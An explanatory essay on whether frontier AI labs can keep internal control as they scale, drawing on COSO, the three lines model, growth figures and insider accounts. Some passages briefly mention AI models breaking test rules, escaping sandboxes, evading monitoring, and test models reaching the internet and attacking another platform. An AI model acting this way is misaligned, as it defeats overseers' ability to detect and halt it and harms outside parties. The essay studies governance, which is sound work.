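# Whether frontier AI laboratories can keep internal control as they move from research to large-scale engineering

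## What internal control means and who holds it in a frontier lab

Internal control is the set of processes by which a company's board, managers and staff gain reasonable assurance that its activities stay within the limits it has set. Accountants developed the idea, but it applies to any organisation whose work can go badly wrong. Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, are a recent and difficult case. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind grew out of small research groups and now run large engineering operations, in which AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) do much of the work. Critics argue that this growth has made it harder for a lab to know what people and programs do on its behalf, to stop them, and to show afterwards what happened. The labs and some outside observers reply that mature engineering brings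 discipline that small research groups lack.

An engineer at a frontier lab may be watching a test of an unreleased model when the model does something the test's rules forbid. She has to tell someone, but it may not be obvious whom. The test may belong to another team, and a launch date may depend on it, so her own manager may lack the authority to stop it. A month later, anyone who wants to know what the model did, who learned of it and who decided to stop or carry on will depend on whatever record remains.

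Olivier (2026), in *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter*, reports that an alert at OpenAI did not lead to the expected stop. OpenAI's November 2026 post *Control Room* describes a system that tracks every job in which a research model produces output, and halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Those 35 seconds begin only after a warning has reached someone entitled to decide and that person has chosen to stop the output.

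OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), which explains how the company meets Californian and European AI rules, outlines the official procedure for handling safety incidents. One way OpenAI may learn of an incident is "employee escalation", in which an employee passes a warning to someone with the authority to act on it. Staff then follow an internal response plan to judge whether the event counts as an incident, how severe it is and which teams to notify. Response teams investigate the cause, contain the damage and write a retrospective if they see a need for one. The framework does not name the person who may halt a test in progress.

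### The COSO definition

The standard definition of internal control comes from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a private body sponsored by five associations of accountants, auditors and finance executives. COSO's *Internal Control — Integrated Framework*, first issued in 1992 and revised in 2013, defines internal control as "a process, effected by an entity's board of directors, management, and other personnel" to provide "reasonable assurance regarding the achievement of objectives" in operations, reporting and compliance. For a lab, an operations objective might be to prevent the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A reporting objective might be to publish accurate safety results, and a compliance objective might be to obey California's law on frontier AI.

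COSO says that people at every level bring about internal control through what they do, so a written policy alone does not meet this definition. It also distinguishes a control that is "present", meaning that someone has designed it and put it in place, from one that is "functioning", meaning that staff still carry it out.

COSO divides the process into five components:

- The control environment is the setting in which people work: the standards the board and senior managers set, the reporting lines, and the incentives and rewards.
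- Risk assessment means working out what could prevent the company from meeting its objectives. COSO includes changes in the company's own business model that may make existing controls ineffective, which is the kind of change that critics of the labs have in mind.
- Control activities are the concrete checks, such as approvals, verifications and the segregation of duties (the person who requests something should not also approve it).
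- Information and communication covers the flow of news up, down and across the organisation, and to outsiders.
- Monitoring activities are the checks on whether all five components still work, with any deficiencies going to managers and, where appropriate, to the board.

The engineer's discovery involves all of these components. She is more likely to speak up if she thinks her managers want to hear bad news, but speaking up achieves little if nobody planned for such an event or gave anyone the power to halt a test. COSO therefore treats the components as interdependent. A company with a major deficiency in one cannot call its system of internal control effective, however good the others are.

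The assurance is only "reasonable" because, as COSO acknowledges, even an effective system can fail. People can misjudge things or make simple errors, managers can override controls, staff can collude to evade them, and outside events can defeat them. One of COSO's examples resembles the case of the unheeded alert: a supervisor responsible for investigating exceptions forgets to do so, or does not investigate far enough to correct the problem. COSO also notes that managers have to make decisions in the time available and under business pressures. In a lab, those pressures include deadlines, revenue and competition, and their effect on safety decisions is called production pressure.

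The remaining limitation on COSO's list is the suitability of the objectives themselves. Internal control keeps a company within limits that the company chose, so a lab that chose lax limits could have excellent internal control and still build something dangerous. A lab could also have strict limits on paper but lack the means to keep to them.

Journal of Accountancy's *COSO creates audit-ready guidance for governing generative AI* reports that COSO issued guidance in February 2026 applying the same five components to the risks of generative AI.

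### Control by owners, by managers and of models

"Control" has at least two other meanings in arguments about AI companies, and writers often run them together with internal control.

One sense of control concerns ownership, meaning who appoints the directors and whose interests they must serve. The dispute over OpenAI's restructuring into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, was about this kind of control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware secured 20 concessions before they let the restructuring proceed. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) considers the most important concession to be the requirement that directors consider only the company's mission, not stockholders' financial interests, in decisions on safety and security.

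The other kind of control is over a model's behaviour. Engineers train a model to follow instructions, confine it to a sandbox (a computing environment cut off from other systems) and watch what it does. OpenAI uses "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

Managers and staff hold internal control, which sits between ownership and technical control. It can fail while the other two hold, as when a team releases a well-behaved model to the public without approval. It can also hold when technical control fails. For example, a model might escape its sandbox, but someone notices and a manager with the authority to shut it down does so within minutes. Whether labs can keep control as they grow depends mainly on managers and staff. Ownership and model behaviour also matter, because a duty on directors has little effect if they never hear of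 a problem, and a model that evades monitoring deprives managers of the information they act on.

### The activities that need control

A training run is the computation that produces a model. A cluster of specialised chips processes very large amounts of data and adjusts the model's weights step by step until the model performs well. A big run can occupy the cluster for weeks or months, so stopping one is expensive.

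An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. Labs evaluate models during training, before release and afterwards. A reassuring result is not conclusive, because better tools or prompts may later reveal abilities the test missed. OpenAI therefore treats a single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what a model might do in real use.

External deployment, or release, makes a model available to people outside the company. Internal deployment is the company's own use of the model, for example to write code or run experiments, often before or without public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, assigns different safeguards to each stage. The company uses sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal deployment, and protections against misuse and misalignment at scale after release. OpenAI's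 legal framework of May 2026 is narrower, because its risk assessments apply to externally deployed models and to internal use only in some cases, where the danger is that a model evades oversight. A check just before release can therefore come months after staff began using the model.

A safety framework is a lab's published policy stating which model capabilities trigger which safeguards, and who decides. METR, a research organisation that evaluates models, compared the policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine had set conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development.

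Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches a "High" threshold must have adequate safeguards before release. At the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that a High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while a Critical one could open new ones. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model at the Critical level. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can find previously unknown security flaws and turn them into working attacks on many well-defended targets, without a human directing each step.

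Labs revise such policies. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was redrafting its Preparedness Framework, and put the computing overhead of its new monitoring at about 20%. Such monitoring uses chips that could otherwise be used for research and products.

### The three lines model

Many large companies divide the work of control according to the three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) maintains. People in first-line roles deliver the company's products and manage the associated risks. Second-line specialists help them manage those risks and also monitor and challenge them. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether the other controls work, reports to the board and makes no management decisions. The IIA's July 2026 update to its statement on the model kept the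 core structure, according to Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*.

Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, applied the model to an AI company. In the first line, research leads, the senior researchers in charge of individual projects, would be initially responsible for risk, and the executive in charge of research or product development would be ultimately responsible. Risk managers and the legal and compliance team would form the second line, though a legal team responsible for ensuring compliance, rather than only writing opinions, would belong to the first. Internal audit, the third line, would examine the work of the other two and report its findings to the board.

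In the engineer's case, she and her research lead are the first line, and they should act at once. Risk or compliance staff should ask whether the response was adequate and whether the same fault exists elsewhere. Internal auditors might sample such events months later and trace how each warning was handled.

Safety teams are hard to place in this scheme. They have the expertise to challenge a project, but Schuett observed that technical safety, ethics and policy teams rarely consider themselves responsible for risk management, and he advised companies against giving them second-line duties. A safety researcher who builds a safeguard for a model and then judges whether it is sufficient has both a first-line and a second-line role. The IIA allows one team to hold both, and it concedes that second-line staff are never fully independent of management.

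The model is popular, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. He cites a 2015 survey of internal auditors in which 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. Critics argue that several layers of responsibility can leave nobody feeling responsible, and that second-line staff may see only what the first line chooses to show them. Schuett also found no public signs in 2022 that the AI labs had adopted the model. It is still a good way to ask who does what, and *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2024) makes a separate case for its third line.

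### Who holds which role

OpenAI describes its internal bodies in its two frameworks. It has also begun to let outside assessors work inside the company, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* set out the terms in November 2026. Anthropic and Google DeepMind set their limits in their own policies. In the versions METR compared, both policies contain conditions for halting release and development, as well as provisions for oversight.

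| Lab | Body or policy | Function |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Internal safety leaders who oversee the Preparedness Framework and recommend safeguards |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Leadership | Approves or rejects the group's recommendations |
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee of the board | Oversees those decisions |
| OpenAI | Board of OpenAI Ireland Limited | Oversees systemic risk for the purposes of EU rules |
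| OpenAI | Incident response teams | Investigate and contain AI safety incidents |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR, Transluce | Outside assessors of alignment, safeguards and monitoring |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | Sets Capability Thresholds and the Required Safeguards for each |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | Sets Critical Capability Levels, at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigation |

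The table omits OpenAI's preparedness team because its status is in dispute. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team, which assessed catastrophic risks from models, in July 2026. OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### A test in four questions

An organisation chart shows who ought to act, but not whether a lab controls a particular activity. One can assess that with four questions, and a lab may do well on some and badly on others.

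1. Does the company know? What the engineer saw is not yet something the company knows in any useful sense. It knows once the news has reached a person who holds the decision right, meaning the recognised authority to start, stop or approve the activity, while there is still time to use it.
2. Can it stop? This takes a decision right and also a mechanism that works. OpenAI built Control Room to keep running when other systems fail, and to halt model output if Control Room itself goes down. Such a mechanism is of little use if staff are unsure who may give the order.
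3. Will it stop? A manager may have the news, the authority and the button, and still let the test run because a launch is two days away. Policies are weak evidence here. Better evidence comes from occasions on which stopping cost the lab something.
4. Can it show what happened? This depends on an audit trail, a protected record of who or what did something, when, and on whose approval, complete enough to reconstruct events.

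Answering the last question often answers the others. When an alert does not lead to a stop, perhaps nobody with authority saw it, someone ordered a stop but the mechanism failed, or somebody read the alert and decided to carry on. Each fault needs a different repair, and without a record of who received the alert and what they did next, the company has to guess which one to make.

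## What changes when a lab moves from research to engineering

Ten researchers who share an office can answer the four questions with almost no effort. Everyone knows who is running which experiment, and anyone can stop one by asking a colleague. Whether this remains as easy when a lab turns to engineering depends on what else changes. People use "turning to engineering" to mean several changes at once, including more staff, bigger computers and paying customers.

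An organisation's operational character is how it works from day to day, described by features that someone inside could observe. Seven of these features are relevant to control.

| Feature | Exploratory research | Large-scale engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of work | An experiment that tests an idea | A change to a system already in use |
| Who sets priorities | The researcher or a small team | Managers, guided by plans and customers |
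| Reach of one change | The team and its own code | Other teams, their systems, sometimes every user |
| Reversibility of errors | The team runs the experiment again | Engineers can restore old software, but not lost computing time or harm to users |
| What people write down | Notes, code, and a paper if the idea works | Specifications, approvals and logs of changes |
| What counts as success | A new finding | A service that works reliably and arrives on time |
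| Who waits for the result | Colleagues and other researchers | Customers, dependent teams and investors |

An experiment is useful if the team learns something from it, even when the idea fails. An engineering change alters a system that other people rely on, so the system must still work afterward. A perfect success rate is therefore good in an engineer, but a researcher who has one is probably picking easy ideas.

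The harm a mistake does depends on how far it spreads and how easily it can be undone. A mistake in a small experiment usually stays inside the team's own code, while the harm from one in a large system varies more. Some engineering errors are easier to undo than people assume, because engineers can often restore yesterday's version of a program within minutes. But they cannot recover a month of wasted computing time, take back an answer that a user has already acted on, or undo the theft of model weights.

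Priorities tend to depend on who is waiting for the work. If nobody outside the team needs the answer, a researcher can switch questions the same afternoon. Once customers have paid and other teams have planned around a date, someone, usually a manager, has to decide whose needs come first.

Engineering's clearest advantage over research is in record-keeping. Researchers publish what worked, while their abandoned attempts survive in notebooks and people's memories. Engineers in a large organisation log who changed what and who approved it, partly because the person who repairs a fault may never have met the person who caused it. But a company can reach engineering scale without keeping such logs.

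### The same training step in 2018 and in 2026

Suppose a researcher on a team of four in 2018 suspects that a language model will learn better if she removes repeated passages from its training text. Without being told to, she writes a filter, adds it to the team's script, starts a run on a few dozen chips on Friday and looks at the result on Monday. If the filter has a fault, she fixes it and runs the experiment again, and the only people who have lost anything are the three colleagues who wanted the chips. The idea may earn a paragraph in a paper if it works; otherwise, she records it only as a line in her notes.

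In his 2025 essay *Reflections on OpenAI*, which the software developer and blogger Willison (2025) quotes at length, former OpenAI engineer Calvin French-Owen placed training on a spectrum from "experimentation" to "engineering". Most ideas start as small experiments, and researchers fold the promising ones into a bigger run. A big run, he wrote, "almost looks like giant distributed systems engineering", with odd, unexpected faults.

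The difference appears when her filter moves into the bigger run, where it becomes part of a data pipeline (the chain of programs that prepares training text) that several teams share. Suppose the filter also deletes a lot of computer code, because code repeats itself. Nobody may notice until an evaluation weeks later shows that the new model programs badly. By then the run has used up its time on the cluster, and a restart would delay the people who test the model, the people who build products on it, and the customers who expect it by a certain date. She no longer decides whether to restart, and she may not be in the meeting where that is decided. The people in the meeting will want to know when the filter went in, who approved it and which other models used it.

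The 2018 half of this example describes a small team, but some projects had already outgrown that scale. OpenAI says it realised in early 2017 that building artificial general intelligence would take billions of dollars of computing. That year its researchers were training a system to play the video game Dota and found that they needed far more computing than they had first imagined. The research therefore required large-scale engineering more than five years before ChatGPT gave the company a mass-market product.

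### Staff, revenue and computing

The most exact growth figures come from Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus a company files with the US securities regulator before first selling shares to the public. Anthropic filed it on 26 October. The company grew from roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Even if nobody had left, more than four in five of the 5,300 had been there less than 21 months.

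Revenue grew faster still. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, reports that Anthropic began commercial sales in 2023 and took in $41 million that year, $386 million in 2024 and almost $4.6 billion in 2025. Its revenue in the first quarter of 2026 exceeded that of all of 2025, then more than doubled in the second quarter. The customer figures come from Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, and the computing expenses from Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*.

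| Anthropic's S-1 figures | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | About 940 (end of 2024) | About 5,300 (30 September 2026) |
| Revenue | $1.163 billion (first half of 2025) | $16.286 billion (first half of 2026) |
| Computing and infrastructure expenses | $2.33 billion (first half of 2025) | $8.95 billion (first half of 2026) |
| Business customers worth over $100,000 a year | 950 (30 September 2025) | 11,900 (2026 filing) |

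In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $3.15 billion on staff and nearly three times as much on computing and infrastructure. Franzen reports that usage-based sales made up 80% of the company's revenue in that period, and that much of its revenue comes without a long-term commitment. A business customer who finds a rival's model better can send the rival more of its work.

Anthropic's own obligations run for years. Tully adds up seven contracts for computing services and equipment to $630 billion, of which $441 billion (70%) is non-cancellable, so Anthropic must pay it whether or not it uses the capacity. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion. Both totals are the writers' own sums, and they plainly count different things. One disclosed lease alone requires about $125.2 billion in rent over five years, or some $25 billion a year, more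 than five times everything Anthropic earned in 2025.

In exploratory research, a team usually sees the result of one experiment before paying for the next. Under these contracts, Anthropic has instead promised to pay for the computers before seeing the results. It will have to cover the rent in the later years with revenue from models that do not exist yet, and nobody knows how good those models will be.

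OpenAI's figures are less complete. French-Owen says it grew from a little over 1,000 people to over 3,000 in a year. Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, drawing on the *Financial Times*, puts OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) at about $40 billion in August 2026, up more than 66% since the end of 2025. Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, from September 2026, discusses whether having a billion users is a disadvantage.

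Releases have also sped up, though the evidence for this is examples rather than a count. OpenAI published GPT-2 in February 2019 and GPT-3 more than a year later. In 2026 it updated GPT-5.6 Sol in August and announced Astra in September. Google showed Gemini 3.5 Pro in May 2026 and promised to release it in June. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the model had missed three deadlines by early August. Google had shipped three smaller models in the meantime, but the two-month delay was still treated as a crisis.

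### Accounts from inside OpenAI

OpenAI's staff disagreed early on about what kind of organisation it was. In 2019 its chief executive, Sam Altman, described competing "tribes" within the company. In Big Think's *The chaos inside OpenAI*, Karen Hao, a journalist who covered OpenAI in those years, recalls a joke that any two employees would describe the company's aims differently. When the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Hao and Charlie Warzel wrote about the crisis for *The Atlantic*. Willison (2023) read their account as strong support for the theory that the dismissal grew out of a quarrel between people who wanted to reach the market quickly and those who wanted more safety research and slower progress. So the turn to products had opponents inside the company, and for several years neither side had clearly won.

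French-Owen arrived after that fight. According to Shibu (2025), in *Here's What It's Like to Work at OpenAI*, he worked at the company from May 2024 to June 2025, and by then he had been there longer than about 70% of his colleagues. He compared OpenAI's origins to Los Alamos, the wartime laboratory that built the atomic bomb. In his account, OpenAI began as a group of scientists and tinkerers who "happened to accidentally spawn the most viral consumer app in history" and then set out to sell to governments and businesses.

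By his account, most of OpenAI's code sat in one shared repository, which held both libraries that Google veterans had built for enormous scale and throwaway notebooks by people fresh from their doctorates. Nobody enforced a common style. Much of the code was built around chat messages and conversations because ChatGPT had succeeded. A researcher's quick experiment and a service with hundreds of millions of users could thus share a codebase, so one change could affect both.

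OpenAI had not adopted every habit of a large engineering company, however. French-Owen wrote that everything ran on the messaging service Slack and that he received about ten emails in his time there. Gizmodo summarized his account as describing a chaotic, bottom-up meritocracy that prizes speed over structure. Researchers still chose many of their own problems, and a team built Codex, the company's coding assistant, in seven weeks. On this evidence, OpenAI in 2025 had the reach of large-scale engineering, but its priorities still came largely from below and much of its record was in chat threads. Those threads keep names and times, but they were never designed to show who approved a change.

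French-Owen is one engineer who left on good terms, and his account is now well over a year old. *Six Months @ OpenAI* (2026), a more recent account by an employee who had come from start-ups, points the same way. It praises how little stood between an idea and its release, and describes the effect of knowing that work would go out to millions of people immediately. It also says that colleagues took obsessive care over details. That care depends on the individual, so a company that relies on it has to keep hiring people who have it.

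Formal structure has changed more than working habits. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which the company disputes, and reassigned its work. Calcalist says that existing groups took over areas such as cybersecurity and biological risk. It calls the team one of the last remnants of an earlier, research-oriented structure, as OpenAI had already closed its teams for "AGI readiness" and "mission alignment". Brockman defended the change as "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". Many engineering companies also make the people who build a system responsible for its safety, but it is unclear whether this leaves anyone free to challenge them.

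### Google DeepMind's turn to products

DeepMind's founders built their reputation on published science, but in April 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, reported that the lab had made publishing harder. It had introduced stricter vetting of papers, more bureaucracy and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI (The Next Web, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). Slashdot quotes one researcher from the same report who could not imagine the lab now releasing the paper on transformers, the 2017 Google design on which large language models depend. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* quotes a former researcher's complaint that the company now "cares more about product".

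According to Berkowitz's summary, DeepMind defended the rules by saying that they spare researchers wasted effort by telling them early which work they can publish, and that the lab still publishes hundreds of papers a year. Both sides may be right. Vetting before publication is an internal control, and it requires people to record decisions that a research group might once have made informally. But it also guards commercial secrets, and outsiders who used to learn about the lab's methods from its papers now learn about some of them later.

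Authority over the lab's priorities has also moved. In June 2025 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, made DeepMind's technology chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the company's chief AI architect. According to Reuters, Pichai wrote in a memo that the aim was to bring models into products with "more seamless integration, faster iteration". In August 2026 Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, gave up the title of chief executive and became chairman. Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and reports directly to Pichai. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that power was shifting from London to Google's headquarters in California and that the lab was losing some of its independence. Google disputed this and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy.

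The scientists behind AlphaFold, the Nobel-winning program that predicts the shapes of proteins, are perhaps the clearest case. PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*, again drawing on the *Financial Times*, reports that DeepMind had reassigned most of the original authors within a year. Some moved to Gemini and others to enzyme design, nuclear fusion or genomics, while almost a quarter of the full-time DeepMind authors had left the company. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads the lab's scientific work, said that "the strategy has evolved" from single grand challenges towards Gemini-powered systems that help scientists and might one day automate parts of their work. The research he described still depends on new discoveries, but it now centres on the same models as the products.

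### Two cases that fit neither column

A lab might use much of its cluster for two months to train a model it never intends to release, because it wants to learn whether a new training method still works at large scale. The run's purpose is research, and it succeeds even if the answer is a clear "no". In most other respects it resembles engineering. Other teams can't use the chips, the two months can't be recovered, and the next commercial model may depend on the result. An unreleased model can also affect people outside the lab. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was only testing reached the internet and attacked another company's platform. If a lab applies its strict procedures only to products, none of them will cover this run.

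A product update can be an experiment too. When ChatGPT searches the web, it splits a question into several queries, some of which limit the search to a single website. Willison describes how an outside firm tracked the share of these single-site queries in August 2026. The share had been between 0.3% and 0.5% for weeks, fell to 0.15% from 3 to 5 August, and jumped to between 16% and 17% on 8 August. OpenAI had announced on 6 August that it was updating GPT-5.6 Sol to be more reliable with facts. The dip would fit a staged rollout or a trial before launch. The firm's figures cover only the prompts it tracks, but a more than thirtyfold jump is hard to explain by chance.

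Updates to a deployed model are normal under iterative deployment, in which a company releases systems in steps and corrects the faults that use reveals. An update is both maintenance, because it alters a working service and engineers can withdraw it, and an experiment, because its makers cannot be sure how a model will behave with a billion people until those people use it. The label the lab chooses affects what a reviewer asks. A reviewer of maintenance would naturally ask whether the service will stay up, but when the update is treated as an experiment on users, someone should also ask what happens to them if the new version is worse and who is watching for that.

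### Where "from research to engineering" goes wrong

The biggest changes are in how many people a lab's work reaches and how many are waiting for its results. A lab with 11,900 large business customers, or a billion users, is a different kind of organisation from one whose audience was other researchers. Errors that use up computing time or affect the public have become harder to undo, while errors in ordinary software have become easier to fix. At DeepMind, managers now have more say over priorities, while first-hand accounts from OpenAI still describe people choosing their own work. The evidence on written records is the thinnest, but it suggests that OpenAI grew faster than its record-keeping.

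The unit of work and the measure of success have changed less than the slogan implies. Developers cannot calculate in advance what a frontier model will do, as an engineer can calculate the load a bridge will carry. They train the model, test it to find out what it can do, and may still miss abilities that appear in use. Research also remains central to the business. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's S-1 as a plan to have AI systems improve their successors, and as a claim that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, the company also states in the filing that its models write a growing share of its code and increasingly perform its research, including safety research.

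Keeping a finished model running for customers is engineering, since the staff know what the service should do and can return to the previous version when it fails. A frontier training run is better described as research at industrial scale. Its managers have to give customers a date and sign contracts for computers before anyone knows what the experiment will produce.

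## The argument that growth weakens control, and the replies

Critics who say that growth has weakened the labs' internal control seldom set out every step of their reasoning. In full, it runs roughly as follows:

1. The members of a small research group control it informally, because they know one another's work.
2. Informal control fails as people, systems and changes multiply.
3. Customers, investors and rivals raise the price of stopping.
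4. Formal controls arrive later than the scale that needs them.
5. So, for a time at least, the company can do more than it can supervise.

The conclusion is that there is a gap, which may close. Some critics make the much stronger claim that a lab which falls behind in this way can never catch up. That claim needs a further assumption, for example that models will always improve faster than controls do, or that an irreversible accident will happen first. A breach that nobody notices for days is good evidence of a gap, but it does little to show that the gap is permanent.

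### Insiders who make the argument

In May 2024 Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, where he had co-led the team working on how to control AI systems far more capable than people. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI dissolved the team and folded its work into other research. Leike ended by telling his former colleagues that he believed they could bring about the cultural change the company needed (Fortune, 2024), so he evidently thought the problem could be fixed.

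David Robinson's essay *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*, published in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026, goes further. Robinson wrote that OpenAI had thrived by trial and error, looking for problems and then improving its guardrails, but that "this approach, by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures". He also warned that the failures are growing in scale as the systems become more capable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes both the sentence and the warning. Robinson had spent three and a half years at the company. He helped draft its Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026).

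Robinson blamed the sprint from one launch to the next, not his colleagues, whom he called smart and hard-working (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He wanted labs to work more like nuclear plants, with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (quoted from his essay in Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*). According to a longer summary in Chinese, 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), he never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience in aviation safety, nuclear safety or financial risk control.

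Robinson objects that OpenAI kept working by trial and error, as researchers do, after its systems had become dangerous. His complaint differs from the five-step argument because he does not claim that the lab had things under control when it was small.

Whether the essay's author profited from OpenAI shares has no bearing on whether he is right, though 凤凰网 reports that many readers dismissed the essay because he presumably had. A better reason for caution is that people who resign and write essays are not a representative sample of a company's staff, since satisfied employees rarely publish their reasons for staying. There is also less testimony of this kind about other labs. When Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned in February 2026, he wrote of how hard it was to let "our values govern our actions", but he gave no specific reason for leaving, according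 to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

### How good was informal control?

The management scholar William Ouchi gave the standard account of informal control in 1979. He asked whether managers understand how the work produces its result, and whether they can measure the result. In a tin can factory they can tell workers exactly what to do, and in a boutique they can count the sales. In a research laboratory they can't specify the work or measure its result very well. It therefore relies on what Ouchi called clan control: choosing members carefully and letting them absorb shared values until they want to do the right thing without instructions. New members need time to absorb those values, so clan control suits groups whose membership changes slowly.

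OpenAI's safety staff seem to have worked partly in this way as late as 2026. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, whom OpenAI had just dismissed, describe a company where people could disagree openly and drew freely on outside experts. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), they say they followed the working norms of the time, while the company says they mishandled sensitive information. Whoever is right, an unwritten norm is a poor way to settle such a dispute, and the three now ask for well-defined internal procedures.

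Defenders of the labs can reply that informal control in research was never good, and cite an example from OpenAI's own early work. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, a 2019 paper by Daniel Ziegler, Nisan Stiennon and colleagues, describes an early experiment in training a language model on people's ratings of its output. Raters compared samples of text, a program learned to predict their preferences as a numerical reward, and the language model was trained to produce text with a higher reward. During one run, a change to the code accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. The model soon produced only sexually explicit text, because the raters had been instructed to give such text very low marks.

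The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when the run had finished. The raters had been marking the output all along but had no way to stop the training. The paper suggests a remedy from car manufacturing, a cord like the one any worker on a Toyota assembly line can pull to stop the line.

The eight team members knew one another's work, yet their informal control still failed overnight. The failure did no harm because the model was small and stayed in the laboratory, and the team could fix the code and start again. The opening premise should therefore be that small groups got by with weak control because their mistakes did little harm and were easy to fix. This change doesn't weaken the conclusion, which requires only that the old methods are inadequate at the new scale, since methods that were inadequate from the start are unlikely to do better there.

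### Normal accidents and high-reliability organisations

As an organization grows, the number of connections between people rises much faster than the number of people. Frederick Brooks, in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), a book about managing large software projects, pointed out that a group of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so ten researchers form 45 pairs. When Anthropic grew from about 940 people to 5,300, the number of pairs rose from roughly 441,000 to 14 million, about a 32-fold increase for a workforce less than six times as large.

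Nobody in a company of 5,300 needs to talk to everyone else. Engineers divide a system into parts, give each part to a team and agree on how the parts connect. Each team can then ignore most of what other teams do. This answers the arithmetic argument, provided that a change in one part has no unexpected effect on another.

The sociologist Charles Perrow studied systems in which that condition fails. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) he described two properties that are dangerous together. One is interactive complexity, in which parts affect one another in ways the designers did not plan and operators cannot immediately understand. The other is tight coupling, in which one event leads quickly to the next and leaves little time to intervene. Perrow called accidents in such systems "normal" because the design makes them likely sooner or later, though they may be rare.

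His main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but workers had left the valves on their pipes closed after maintenance, so no water got through. Pressure rose in the reactor, and a relief valve opened but then failed to close. A light in the control room indicated that the valve had received the signal to close, which the operators took to mean that it had closed. They believed the reactor held too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted. Each fault was small and familiar, but nobody had foreseen the combination.

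Perrow also charted organisations by complexity and tightness of coupling. Nuclear plants scored high on both. He classed research and development firms as complex but loosely coupled, since a failed experiment usually leaves people time to work out what went wrong. When a lab turns to large-scale engineering, its work remains complex but loses much of this slack, as the shared data pipeline and the fixed launch date in the earlier training example illustrate. Perrow thought that no organisation could manage the combination well, and he recommended abandoning nuclear power. Tight coupling calls for central authority and drilled responses, whereas complexity calls for people on the spot who are free to improvise.

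In the 1980s Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues at Berkeley studied organisations that ought to have had such accidents but mostly did not. These included American aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station, and became known as high-reliability organisations. The group found that decisions on a carrier followed formal rank in quiet periods, but moved to whoever knew most about the problem when aircraft were landing every minute. Even a junior sailor on the deck could stop flight operations. Several people listened to the same radio traffic so that one might catch another's mistake. In a story often repeated in this literature, a seaman on the carrier *Carl Vinson* reported that he had lost a tool on the deck, where a jet engine might have sucked it in. Officers sent the aircraft in the air to bases on land until the crew found the tool.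 The next day the seaman received a commendation at a formal ceremony.

The carriers achieved this with very young crews and constant turnover. This is the best objection to the claim that growth and turnover destroy control. New people weaken a clan, but an organisation can still keep control if it trains them relentlessly and has them check one another.

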